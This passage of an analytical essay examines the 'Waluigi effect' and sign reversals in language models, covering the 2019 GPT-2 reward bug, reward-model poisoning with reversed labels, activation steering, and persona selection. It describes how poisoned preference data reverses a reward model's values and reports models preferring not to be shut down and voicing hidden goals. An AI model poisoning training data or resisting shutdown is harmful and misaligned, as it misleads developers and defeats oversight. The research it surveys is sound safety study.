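The same list shows that this does little to determine which opposite appears. Five traits have 32 patterns of signs, so there are 31 ways to flip at least one trait. Once the model has the original character, choosing among all 32 patterns takes only five bits. Flipping every sign gives a rude, somewhat conservative racist who is a little stupid and only slightly deceitful. Flipping only politeness gives a blunt assistant who tells the truth, while flipping only deceitfulness gives a charming one who lies.

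The remaining explanation is that heroes in stories usually have antagonists, and a reader who has met the hero can often guess the antagonist by inverting the hero's traits. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs, live simply and want a family, while Cruella De Vil hates dogs, is cruel, and wants money and fur. Even this inversion is partial, since Cruella speaks the same language as Roger and Anita and plans at least as well.

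Research on words gives the general idea some support. Mohammad and colleagues found that strongly contrasting words occur together in text significantly more often than random pairs do, and more often than near-synonyms. Earlier researchers suggested that writers put opposites side by side because the contrast is rhetorically useful. The text a network learns from will therefore contain "honest" and "dishonest" in similar contexts. But this research covers only pairs of words, and Nardo extended the idea to whole characters.

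The three explanations also predict different characters, even if they have a common root. The pairing of heroes and villains suggests a villain, while the pairing of rules and rule-breakers suggests a rebel. Nardo describes a rebel, calling the waluigi more "criminal or rebellious" than evil. Bob, for example, lies to the breakfast police but is the hero of his book. How bad a rebel is depends on the rule. An assistant told never to mention its feelings might rebel by talking about them, without wishing anyone harm. Nardo adds that such a character may still harm real people, by intention or by accident.

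One commenter compares the waluigi to the evil twin in television dramas, who is usually the same as the original except in one key respect. The commenter thinks this could be good if the twin stays friendly and merely talks about forbidden subjects, but very bad if the reversed trait is one that people need an AI to have. In that case, the result might be a near miss that is worse than extinction, because everything else about the character would still work.

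### Does training really bring it closer?

Several readers doubted the main claim in their replies. One called it a bizarre way to describe what had happened, because OpenAI's training ChatGPT to be nice had made mean behavior harder to get. This reader argued that people talked about mean behavior more because it had become more remarkable. Another thought the evidence came largely from Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in early 2023, and that poor training might explain that case just as well.

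The argument from short descriptions also has a weakness, because the length of a description depends on the language, and a language model already has words for most traits before anyone trains it to be an assistant. One critic counted tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. A prompt can call up Captain Picard from *Star Trek* in two tokens, and "evil" adds one more. That word acts as the sign that inverts the character, and it makes up a third of the description, which isn't negligible. The model also didn't need any training as Picard before it could play the evil version. The opposites of simple traits like kindness already had short descriptions before assistant training.

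Nardo's inequality can still hold, because it compares the opposite character described from scratch with the same character described by way of the original. But the Waluigi effect requires comparing a model before and after training. Another reader proposed testing whether a trained model produces more opposite behavior than the raw model it came from.

Nardo did cite one set of experiments, in which Perez and colleagues found that models more often expressed certain worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down, after more training on human preferences. A critic replied that most of the changes in the same experiments went the way the trainers wanted. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose, while narcissism and psychopathy fell. If training on a trait generally strengthened its opposite, these traits should have moved the other way. The tests also consisted mostly of single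 yes-or-no answers, so they couldn't show a character turning into its opposite during a conversation.

The modest version of the claim is easier to defend against these objections. A model that can play an honest assistant has to represent dishonesty in some form, and specifying a dishonest assistant takes little further information. The essay's arguments don't establish that training makes the model more likely to play one.

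### Does the opposite take over for good?

*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* also conjectures that opposite characters are attractors, states that a conversation tends to enter and not leave. A secret croissant lover can praise or condemn croissants, depending on who is listening, but a sincere croissant hater can only condemn them. One line of praise therefore rules out the sincere hater, while no amount of condemnation rules out the secret lover. Nardo therefore argued that every long enough conversation ends with the waluigi. Bing's chatbot seemed to fit, since it had turned rude in several published conversations and hadn't become polite again.

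The first reply pointed out a mistake in the reasoning. When a character condemns croissants, that is evidence against its secretly loving them, though not proof. Suppose a sincere character always says A, a false one says A or B with equal probability, and the model begins by giving each character a probability of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the sincere character, so after ten in a row, the probability of the false one has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1025. At the start, the chance that a B will ever appear never exceeds one half, however long the conversation goes on, because the sincere character has half the probability and never says B.

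Other commenters defended part of the conjecture by pointing out that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten letters, the probability of the false character never falls below 1/1025, so each new letter has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a B. If the false character keeps saying B after its first B, the model will eventually get stuck in that character.

The wait can be very long, though. After the first ten letters, it averages about 2,050 more. With a memory of a hundred letters, the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Language models can take in far more than a hundred letters, so in this toy example limited memory wouldn't matter in practice.

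Nardo answered that training would already have removed the characters who give themselves away half the time, and that those left would be good at pretending. This slows the learning. If the false character says B only once in a hundred letters, a hundred A's reduce its probability from 50 percent to about 27 percent. A character who behaves perfectly until it meets some trigger phrase leaves no evidence before then. But better pretending also means fewer slips, and with unlimited memory the chance of ever seeing one still can't exceed the probability the model gave the false character at the start. That initial probability matters more than the length of the conversation, and we can't determine it from the argument.

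The conjecture also holds only if the change is permanent. Many stories have characters who only seemed bad, such as Captain Renault in *Casablanca*, or who reform. Some readers reported that ChatGPT went back to its normal manner after a single bad answer, and that Bing's chatbot sometimes did too. In another reader's experiment, a model wrote histories of a fictional AI. The AI often conquered the world by force, but about half the time it turned benevolent later in the same story. The same reader wrote that most of the states in which models did get stuck were endless repetitions of some phrase.

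Nardo conceded much of this in the replies, accepting that the switch isn't inevitable, that a model can also fall into repetition, and that the original argument was sloppy. It is still plausible that one villainous line changes a reader's opinion of a character much faster than one kind line changes it back.

Several people inferred from the conjecture that if characters turn into their opposites, developers could train a villain and wait for it to become good. Nardo replied that a character introduced as only pretending to be harmful will probably do a number of harmful things. Negating a number twice gives the original number, so −(−V) is V, but negating a word twice often doesn't give the original meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can be "not unhappy" without being happy. The opposite of an opposite assistant may likewise be a third character that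 nobody intended.

### Three rankings of the same futures

An opposite character can still want the future that a negated value function ranks highest. V ranks the five futures in this order, from best to worst: flourishing, ordinary life, extinction, subjugation and the worst suffering. The table compares the rankings of V and −V with those of two characters, a sadist who needs living victims and a tyrant who wants obedient subjects. The characters' rankings are guesses about what such people would prefer. A rank of 1 is the highest.

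| Outcome | V | −V | Sadist | Tyrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ordinary life | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Extinction | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Subjugation | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Worst suffering | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **Rank correlation with V** | +1 | −1 | −0.7 | +0.1 |

The last row measures how far each ranking agrees with V. For each outcome, take the difference *d* between its two ranks, square it, and add up the five squares. With five outcomes, the rank correlation is then

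ρ = 1 − (Σ*d*²) / 20

The squares add up to 40 for −V, which gives −1, a complete reversal. They add up to 34 for the sadist and 18 for the tyrant.

The tyrant's preferences are almost unrelated to V. It dislikes extinction, which would leave nobody to rule, and has little use for people in too much agony to obey. It prefers a flourishing world to the worst suffering, which matches the ranking under V, even though most people would call a murderous tyrant the opposite of a helpful assistant.

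The sadist is further from V but is still not its negation, because it ranks extinction last. Given a choice between extinction and a flourishing world, the −V agent would choose extinction, while the sadist would choose the flourishing world because it could torment the people there later. It would even deflect an asteroid to save them. If every outcome were available, however, both agents would choose the one with the worst suffering.

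So a character whose correlation with V is well short of −1 can still prefer the worst suffering to every other outcome. Of the 120 ways to rank five outcomes, 24 put the worst suffering first, and only one of those is the exact reverse of V. The correlation also doesn't determine the first choice. A destroyer who wants everyone dead and otherwise agrees with −V would rank extinction first, followed by worst suffering, subjugation, ordinary life and flourishing. Its correlation with V is −0.7, the same as the sadist's, but given a free choice it would kill everyone rather than make them suffer.

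Some opposite characters would not fit in the table. A liar could want any of the five futures and lie to get it. A saboteur who only wants other people's plans to fail will work against a flourishing world if people are building one, and against extinction if people are plotting it. A fool may sincerely want everyone to flourish but be bad at bringing it about.

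## What happens when a sign is reversed in a language model

The rankings above apply to agents that can choose freely among whole futures. A language model chooses words, and its developers never give it V, so a sign error has to occur somewhere else. It can occur in the reward that training maximizes, or in the labels a reward model learns people's preferences from. It can also occur after training, when someone adds or subtracts a direction inside the network to change its behavior.

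### What training with a penalty aims for

Training on preferences maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. We can work out exactly how an ideally trained model would then respond. Take one prompt, and let π(y) be the probability of response y. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier λ for that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

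r(y) − β(log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

So log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) equals r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives this proof and adds that the solution is unique, because the objective has a single peak. Lambert gets there another way, by rewriting the objective until all that remains is a KL divergence between π and the formula above, plus a term that π can't affect. A KL divergence is never below zero, so the best π is the one that makes it zero.

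Training therefore starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference model towards high-reward responses. One extra point of reward multiplies the odds of a response by about 2.7 if β is 1, and by about 1.3 if β is 4. A response that the reference model never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

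Now put a minus sign in front of r and leave the penalty alone. The derivation didn't depend on the sign of r, so the new optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(−r(y)/β)

Some developers use this formula on purpose, to train a model to minimize a cost. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) derives it with the cost in place of r. Reversing a model's reward therefore has the same effect as mistaking the reward for a cost.

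Suppose the reference model has four kinds of response to some prompt, with the made-up probabilities and scores below.

| Response | Reference model | r | Trained on r, β = 1 | Trained on −r, β = 1 | Trained on −r, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 60% | 2 | 93.4% | 1.6% | 42.5% |
| Bland | 30% | 0 | 6.3% | 5.9% | 35.0% |
| Insulting | 9% | −2 | 0.3% | 13.1% | 17.3% |
| Gibberish | 1% | −6 | under 0.001% | 79.4% | 5.2% |

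With β at 1, the reversed model writes gibberish about four times in five and insults the user about one time in eight. With β at 4, helpful text is still the most common response, and someone who tried the model a few times might mistake it for an ordinary model of poor quality. Insults are not the most common response at any value of β in this example, because as β falls, gibberish becomes more common than insults before insults become more common than bland text.

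That result depends on the low score for gibberish. If the reward model scored gibberish at −2, the same as an insult, the reversed model at β = 1 would insult the user 59 percent of the time and write gibberish 7 percent of the time.

So it matters what real reward models score lowest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open-source reward models by having them score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies have about 128,000 to 256,000 entries, including scraps of computer code and blank space. A small model built on Google's Gemma scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, above 4. Its lowest scores, below −9, went to slurs and words such as "massacres" and "murdering" rather than to scraps of code. A one-word answer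 is an easy case, though, and a long string of noise might still score lower than a long insult.

Christian and colleagues also found that reward models trained for similar purposes ranked tokens quite differently, so reversing two of them could produce two different kinds of bad text. The scores distinguished between good answers more finely than between bad ones, which would give a reversed model a less precise target than the original had. Some reward models also gave low scores to the names of certain groups of people, possibly as a side effect of training against harmful text. Reversing the sign would turn these mistaken low scores into high ones.

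A reversed reward can show up during training as a large KL divergence from the reference model. In the example with β = 1, the divergence is 0.31 for the model trained on r and 3.37 for the model trained on −r, because low-rated responses were rare in the reference model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, practitioners watch this number during training, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. With β = 4, however, the reversed model's divergence is only 0.11, and a developer who checked nothing else would probably miss the error.

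### The GPT-2 bug of 2019

OpenAI has reversed a reward by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. The model read 32 to 64 tokens of a story and wrote 24 more. Human raters picked the happiest of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. About 5,000 choices were enough to train it. When the signs were correct, raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time.

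The raters also had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive.

While the team was reorganizing its code, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. The model quickly learned to write nothing but sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after it finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a training run that had gone wrong, much as workers in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

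A novelist asked for the opposite of a happy continuation would probably write a sad one. The reversed GPT-2 instead wrote explicit text, which the raters had been told to rate lowest. That rule had little to do with happiness, but it was part of the score, so the minus sign reversed it too. The same could have happened to a formatting rule. Ziegler and colleagues gave a fixed score of −1 to continuations without a period in the right place, and if the bug also affected that score, leaving out the period would have scored +1.

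A model under a KL penalty could still write only explicit text, because restricting it to responses that have a total probability *p* under the reference model adds a divergence of only log(1/*p*). If one continuation in a thousand was explicit, the divergence would be 6.9. In the ordinary runs for this task, the team adjusted β to keep the divergence near 10, which would allow the model to write only continuations that the reference model would produce once in about 22,000 tries. The penalty kept the grammar close to ordinary English but still allowed the subject to change.

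Without the penalty, a model produces nonsense even when the sign is correct. In a related test, Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on an automatic score for positive sentiment without the penalty. One continuation began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The human raters had only compared text written by a language model, so the reward model had not been trained on strings like this, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent.

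### Does OpenAI's explanation fit the formula?

Ziegler and colleagues explain that reversing the reward alone would normally have made the text incoherent, but that the bug "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty." The model therefore optimized for negative sentiment while staying close to natural language. OpenAI's 2019 blog post about the same work, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*, gives this account in almost the same words.

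Read literally, the explanation doesn't work. If both signs are reversed, training maximizes

−E[r] + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the model earns more the further it moves from the reference model. This objective has no single peak in the middle. Its maximum puts all the probability on one response, the one with the largest value of −r(y) + β log(1/π_ref(y)), so the winner is a response that is both badly rated and rare. In the example with β = 1, the values are −1.5 for helpful text, 1.2 for bland text, 4.4 for insults and 10.6 for gibberish, and the model would write gibberish every time. Automatic adjustment of β would make things worse. It raises β when the divergence is too large, and here a larger β would pay the model to move further still.

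The account does make sense if the penalty's sign changed twice. Ziegler and colleagues put the penalty inside the total reward that training maximizes:

R = r − β log(π / π_ref)

Suppose the bug put a minus sign in front of R as a whole and also changed the sign of the penalty inside it. Then

−(r + β log(π / π_ref)) = −r − β log(π / π_ref)

The penalty again discourages divergence from π_ref, and only r has changed sign, so the optimum is π_ref · exp(−r/β), as derived above. This reading also explains the remark about incoherent text, since reversing R alone would reward divergence.

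Neither of OpenAI's accounts shows the faulty code, so the double reversal is an inference from the outcome, and the exact mistake remains unsettled. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a popular retelling by Writer, attributes everything to a single flipped minus sign. One sign directly in front of r would produce the same formula, but OpenAI describes two reversals. Whichever mistake occurred, the coherent output means that the penalty must still have been keeping the model near ordinary language.

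This incident is behind the fears in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*. They are reasonable about the slip itself, which was easy to make and turned a working system into a very bad one while nobody was watching. But the reversed score rated only 24 tokens of a story, so even the lowest-rated output was just an unpleasant paragraph.

### Small reversals in ordinary training

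Even with the correct sign, training contains many small reversals. In one common method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. A response's advantage is its score minus that average. Suppose four responses should score 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the third response has an advantage of −0.5 and should become less likely. If the reward model overrates it by 1.2 points, the average rises to 0.8, the advantage becomes +0.4, and training makes the response more likely instead.

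Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) assume in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that errors like this often cause reward hacking, in which the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses stalls or falls. For each response, they calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to switch the sign of the advantage, and give less weight to responses where a small change would be enough. Their method beat existing methods in most of their comparisons on two standard tasks.

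These reversals affect single responses and don't all push the model in the same direction, so they make it worse without turning it into the opposite of what its developers wanted.

### Reversed labels

If someone swaps the labels in the preference data, so that the worse response in each pair counts as the better one, the errors all go in the same direction. In theory, this is equivalent to reversing the reward. The standard formula for the probability that raters prefer A to B depends only on the difference in reward, r(A) − r(B), so swapping every label flips the sign of the rewards that best fit the data.

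In practice, someone might swap only some of the labels, on one subject, and use them to further train a reward model that has already learned from correct ones. Puri and Prakash (2026) tried this in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* with two leading open reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, already trained by their makers on 26 million preference pairs. They generated questions in eight areas of everyday advice and, for each question, a sound answer and a plausible but harmful one with similar length and hedging. They labeled the harmful answer as the better one and trained each reward model on 1,000 such pairs, either all medical or all financial.

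They tested the reward models on 799 new pairs from all eight areas, written by a different AI model so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognizing the first model's style. They also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favored the politer one. The table shows the share of pairs in which the Llama reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

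| Test | Before | Politeness control | Reversed, medical | Reversed, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice in all eight areas | 0% | 9.5% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Relationship advice only | 0% | 2% | 55% | 90% |
| Eight open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |
| **Average lead of the harmful answer, advice** | −37.1 | −3.0 | +2.6 | +3.6 |

A second table in the same paper gives 95.5 percent instead of 97.6 for the financial version. Training on a thousand reversed pairs about medicine reversed most of the model's preferences about home repairs, law and computer security. In the control, the same amount of training on politeness left nine out of ten preferences unchanged, which shows that the content of the pairs caused the reversal.

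The reversal was much weaker outside the advice format, and it varied widely among the open-ended questions, which come from the original research on emergent misalignment. The financial version preferred the harmful answer in 90 percent of pairs for a question about a husband, 18 percent for one about being ruler of the world, and 3 percent for one about historical figures. Roughly, the more a question resembled a request for practical advice, the more the preference had changed.

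The last row of the table also rules out an exact negation. If training had turned r into −r, the average lead of the harmful answer would have gone from −37.1 to +37.1, but it went to about +3. Much of that shrinkage comes from the training procedure, since the control's lead also shrank, to −3.0. The procedure doesn't explain why the models kept their preferences on other subjects, though. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Llama model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 79.0 after the financial training and to 78.5 after the medical training. Both scores were still higher than the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9, and both versions still recognized correct mathematics and accurate facts most of the time.

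So the retrained reward model has one part of its values reversed and the rest more or less in place. A language model trained on its scores would be rewarded for accurate algebra and bad advice about savings, so it would resemble the saboteur with the tax return more than a machine that minimizes its score on everything. This is a prediction, because Puri and Prakash didn't train such a model. They point out that developers routinely download reward models from public sites, and a five-point drop on a benchmark would be unlikely to deter them.

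The internal changes in the retrained models also differ from a change of sign. A reward model of this kind turns a response into a long list of numbers, then scores it by comparing the list with one direction, which is the same for every response. Multiplying that direction by −1 would reverse every preference. Training could have done this, but the direction barely moved. The lists for sound and harmful answers moved closer together, which also happened in the control. The lists for harmful answers then turned further towards the scoring direction than those for sound answers, which happened only with the reversed labels.

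### Language models trained on the same pairs

Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary language models on the same reversed pairs, either by imitating the harmful answers or by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO solves the formula for the KL-penalized optimum for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Developers can therefore fit the language model directly to the preference pairs without a separate reward model, and swapping every label targets the same reversed optimum as flipping the sign of r.

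A language model doesn't score answers, so the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to them, adjusted for length. The Llama language model assigned the harmful answer a higher probability in 25 percent of pairs before training, 54 to 56 percent after imitation, and 67 to 71 percent after DPO. For the Qwen model, the figure rose from 23 percent to 46 or 47 percent with imitation, but only to 30 or 31 percent with DPO. The reward models had reached 88 percent or more on the same test. Because the two measures differ, the size of the gap between the language models and the reward models is uncertain, but it is large in all the comparisons.

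The language models' output changed even less. On the open-ended questions, the models trained by imitation gave misaligned answers between 1.2 and 8 percent of the time. Those trained with DPO gave none in 800 tries, although one of them now assigned harmful advice a higher probability than sound advice in most pairs. A model may be very unlikely to write either answer in a pair, in which case changing which one is more probable has no visible effect.

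This difference makes sense to me. A reward model only ranks two finished answers, and a small turn in its internal space can reverse the ranking. A language model has to produce the answer word by word, and it starts with strong habits about how an assistant talks.

### Away from the Assistant

Researchers can also reverse a sign inside a trained network. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations over responses that show a trait, subtract the average over responses that don't, and treat the difference as a direction for the trait. Steering means adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model runs. A negative multiple should move the model the other way, so a natural guess is that the model will show the opposite trait.

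In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor and jester to hive mind. In each role, the models answered 240 questions, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work, under five different prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. This direction was nearly the same in all three models, and the default Assistant was almost at one end of it.

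Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were also at the Assistant's end. At the other end were bards, tricksters and bohemians in Gemma, wanderers and exiles in Qwen, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans in Llama. In a similar analysis of traits, "transparent" and "grounded" were at the Assistant's end, and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" were at the other. An enigmatic character isn't transparent, but it can be enigmatic without lying.

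The method partly explains this. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the default Assistant's average activations minus the average over all the other roles. Subtracting it moves a model towards a mixture of those roles, and most of the 275 aren't villains. In Qwen, the hackers, spies, saboteurs and smugglers cluster at one end of a different direction, with caregivers and counselors at the other. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant end, the models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often as having a religious purpose.

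Steering models away from the Assistant had effects consistent with this account. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the laboratory that built it. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, in the role of a software debugger, it gave its name as C-17 and spoke of praying to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose when steered to the extreme.

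In another experiment, the models first played a role and then received a harmful request, for example about running a ransomware attack. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. Leaving the Assistant makes a harmful character possible, but the choice of character also matters. Steering models away from the Assistant made them only slightly more likely to comply with role-play prompts designed to get harmful answers, while steering them towards it made them much less likely to comply.

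Models also move along the axis when nobody steers them. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or editing, and drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. A model's position after each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on its previous position. That counts against the conjecture that conversations get stuck in an opposite character, although the earlier conversation also shapes the user's latest message.

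### Subtracting a trait

Subtracting the direction for a single trait, such as kindness or extraversion, sometimes produces the opposite trait and sometimes only the trait's absence, depending largely on how researchers build the direction. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses pairs of prompts in which one encourages a trait and the other draws out its named opposite, so the negative side is chosen in advance. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compares a trait with neutral behavior instead, and there subtraction makes responses more neutral. A direction from neutral to kind is built without examples of cruelty, so subtracting it can make a model less kind but need not make it cruel.

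When the opposite is well defined, adding and subtracting directions can work well. *PERSONA* (2026) steers a model and then gives it a standard personality questionnaire. Adding the direction for "outgoing" and subtracting the one for "compassionate" made the model score high on extraversion and lower on agreeableness. Adding "outgoing" and subtracting "solitary" raised extraversion more than adding "outgoing" alone. The direction for "dependable" had a less regular effect, perhaps because training had already made the model about as conscientious as it could be.

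*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that removing one trait while keeping another is easiest when their directions are unrelated or opposed, and gets harder as the directions become more aligned. In its experiments, subtraction had little effect on closely aligned pairs. If a model represents dishonesty and malice in similar directions, subtracting one will probably change the other too.

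Subtraction can also remove more than intended. *Personality Vector* (2025) works with the model's weights instead of its activations, taking the difference between a model trained to have a trait and the original. Subtracting a "high extraversion" difference lowered the model's extraversion score, and subtracting a "low extraversion" difference raised it. But the altered models also reverted to disclaimers about being an AI without feelings, because every personality difference contained some general conversational skill that was subtracted along with the trait.

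Some behaviors have no opposite, so subtracting a feature linked to them can at most eliminate them. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted a feature linked to checking a mathematical answer from several angles. This reduced the number of such checks from about 13 per response to 9. Stronger steering could have reduced it to zero.

### When adding a trait removes it

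Adding a trait's own direction to a model can weaken that trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) scores traits from 0 to 100 before and after this steering, and defines a trait as steerable if its score starts below 70 and rises by at least 10 points. For some traits, the score fell.

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports directions that are excellent detectors of a trait but consistently suppress it when added. The study examined attention heads, the small components through which a network moves information between words, in three models and for five traits, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. One direction in a Qwen model distinguished wealth-seeking answers from others almost perfectly, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

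A running heater is good evidence that the weather is cold, but turning the heater on warms the house. Similarly, part of a network could become active when a trait is present and counteract it. Torop and colleagues can often recognize an inverted direction from its effect on later heads, before the model generates any text, though they don't claim to have found the cause of the inversion. Their test classified 81 percent of 90 directions correctly. They used it to correct the signs in a well-known method that steers many heads at once, and the corrected version worked better in 27 of 30 experiments.

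In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) report inversions in whole layers. They built standard steering directions for four tasks from pairs of good and bad examples, and on three of the tasks the direction had the wrong sign at most layers. They then isolated the part of each direction to which the model's output was most sensitive. Steering with that part alone had the opposite of the intended effect on 53 to 100 percent of inputs in each of the 36 combinations of model, task and layer they tried.

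Subtracting a steering direction from a model doesn't necessarily produce the opposite behavior. If an engineer subtracts an "honesty" direction, the model could lie, give evasive answers, turn poetic, converse poorly or become slightly more honest, and the engineer has to look at the output to find out which.

### What remains in the deployed model

These reversals leave different things behind after training. The finished product normally doesn't include the reward model. Christian and colleagues describe reward models as disposable intermediaries, and Ziegler and colleagues kept theirs in a separate network from the start, after several failed attempts to combine it with the language model. A chatbot in use today therefore usually contains no r for a stray minus sign to reverse. An exception is a product that writes several drafts and uses a reward model to pick the best. A sign error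 there would make it pick the worst draft, but a normally trained model would still have written the drafts.

A reversed reward during training shapes a model's habits. The faulty GPT-2 wrote explicit text because training had made such text likely. It didn't score each continuation and look for ways to lower the score, as an agent maximizing −V would do with every new opportunity. Its makers could have used the raters' instructions to predict what it would do on a familiar kind of passage. On an unfamiliar task, the old score would be a poor guide to the model's behavior, because the model no longer had access to that score.

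Reversed labels corrupt the scorer before it is used to train a language model, and the same scorer can be used to train many models. Experiments so far suggest that reversed labels produce harmful preferences on some subjects and leave ordinary competence on the rest.

Directions for traits and characters, by contrast, are part of the deployed network, and anyone with access to its activations can push along them at any time. A prompt or an emotional conversation can have a similar effect without that access. The model usually takes on another character, such as a hermit, a demon or an economist from São Paulo, because post-training has only made one of its possible characters the default.

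## Why an opposite character is the likelier failure

A language model that goes badly wrong is more likely to turn into an opposite character than into a minimizer of V. Its training text is full of villains and liars but contains hardly any minimizers of human value. Later training mostly selects among characters the network can already play. In addition, no known part of a finished network stores V with a sign that could be flipped. Critics mainly dispute the claim about later training, which also has the most experimental support.

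### What the text contains

Novels, trial transcripts and forum quarrels are full of people who lie, cheat and take revenge, so a network that predicts such text well must be able to write their lines. Minimizers of V are much rarer in such text. Some fictional demons and torturers come close, but even they have grudges, favorites and plans of their own. A true minimizer would also be very hard to write, because the author would have to work out, for every line, which action leads to the lowest-ranked outcome, and most authors would settle for writing someone very cruel instead.

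When a model plays an AI villain, it also seems to use a stock character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a few words about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on the AI characters in its pretraining text.

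The characters in a model's training text affect how the assistant behaves. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which increasing the share of pretraining text about badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse after post-training, while adding text about well-behaved systems made it behave better. Human characters can also have this effect. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models only on third-person stories about people, and the assistants took on traits of the characters they resembled.

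### Training as evidence about a character

In the persona selection model, pretraining leaves a network with many hypotheses about who the Assistant might be, each with a probability. Marks and colleagues treat every later training example as evidence about them. Characters who would have been likely to write the example become more probable, and the rest become less so. This is Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) = P(character) × P(example | character) / P(example)

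Suppose the example is code with a security flaw that the user didn't ask for and the answer doesn't mention. The numbers below are made up.

| Character | Before | Chance of writing such code | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 98% | 0.1% | 0.00098 | 20% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 10% | 0.00150 | 30% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 0.00250 | 50% |

The products add up to 0.00498, and dividing each one by that total gives the last column. A single example has raised the probability of the malicious character from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2. Its odds relative to the benign character started at 1 to 196, but it is 500 times as likely to write such code.

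Although the example was only about code, the malicious character's other traits also affect answers on other subjects. If it gives harmful answers to half of all questions on those subjects, and the benign and careless characters never do, the overall rate of harmful answers on them rises from 0.25 percent to 25 percent.

The probability of a minimizer of V rises much less. If it starts at one in a million, and a minimizer would be certain to write the flawed code, it ends at about 0.02 percent. More examples would make the minimizer more likely relative to a villain who sabotages only half of all programs, but some villains sabotage every program. They explain the examples just as well and start out far more likely, so the minimizer remains far less likely than they are, however many examples are added.

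Real training follows this arithmetic only loosely. In the calculation, a second example of the same kind would raise the malicious character to 89 percent and a third to 98 percent, so thousands of examples should leave no doubt. Trained models stay much more mixed. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version, in which training only updates probabilities, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

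### When the user asks for the flaw

Suppose the user requests insecure code, perhaps for a class on computer security. If benign, careless and malicious programmers would each write it with probability 0.9, the factor cancels and their probabilities stay at 98, 1.5 and 0.5 percent. Even if the malicious programmer would write it with probability 0.95, its probability rises only from 0.50 to 0.53 percent.

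Developers can exploit this through inoculation prompting, which means rewriting the training prompts so that they request or allow the unwanted behavior. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully when praised for bullying but learns to act when praised for playing a bully in the school play. If training simply pushed a network towards harmful output, rewriting the prompts would make little difference, because the output is the same either way.

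### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

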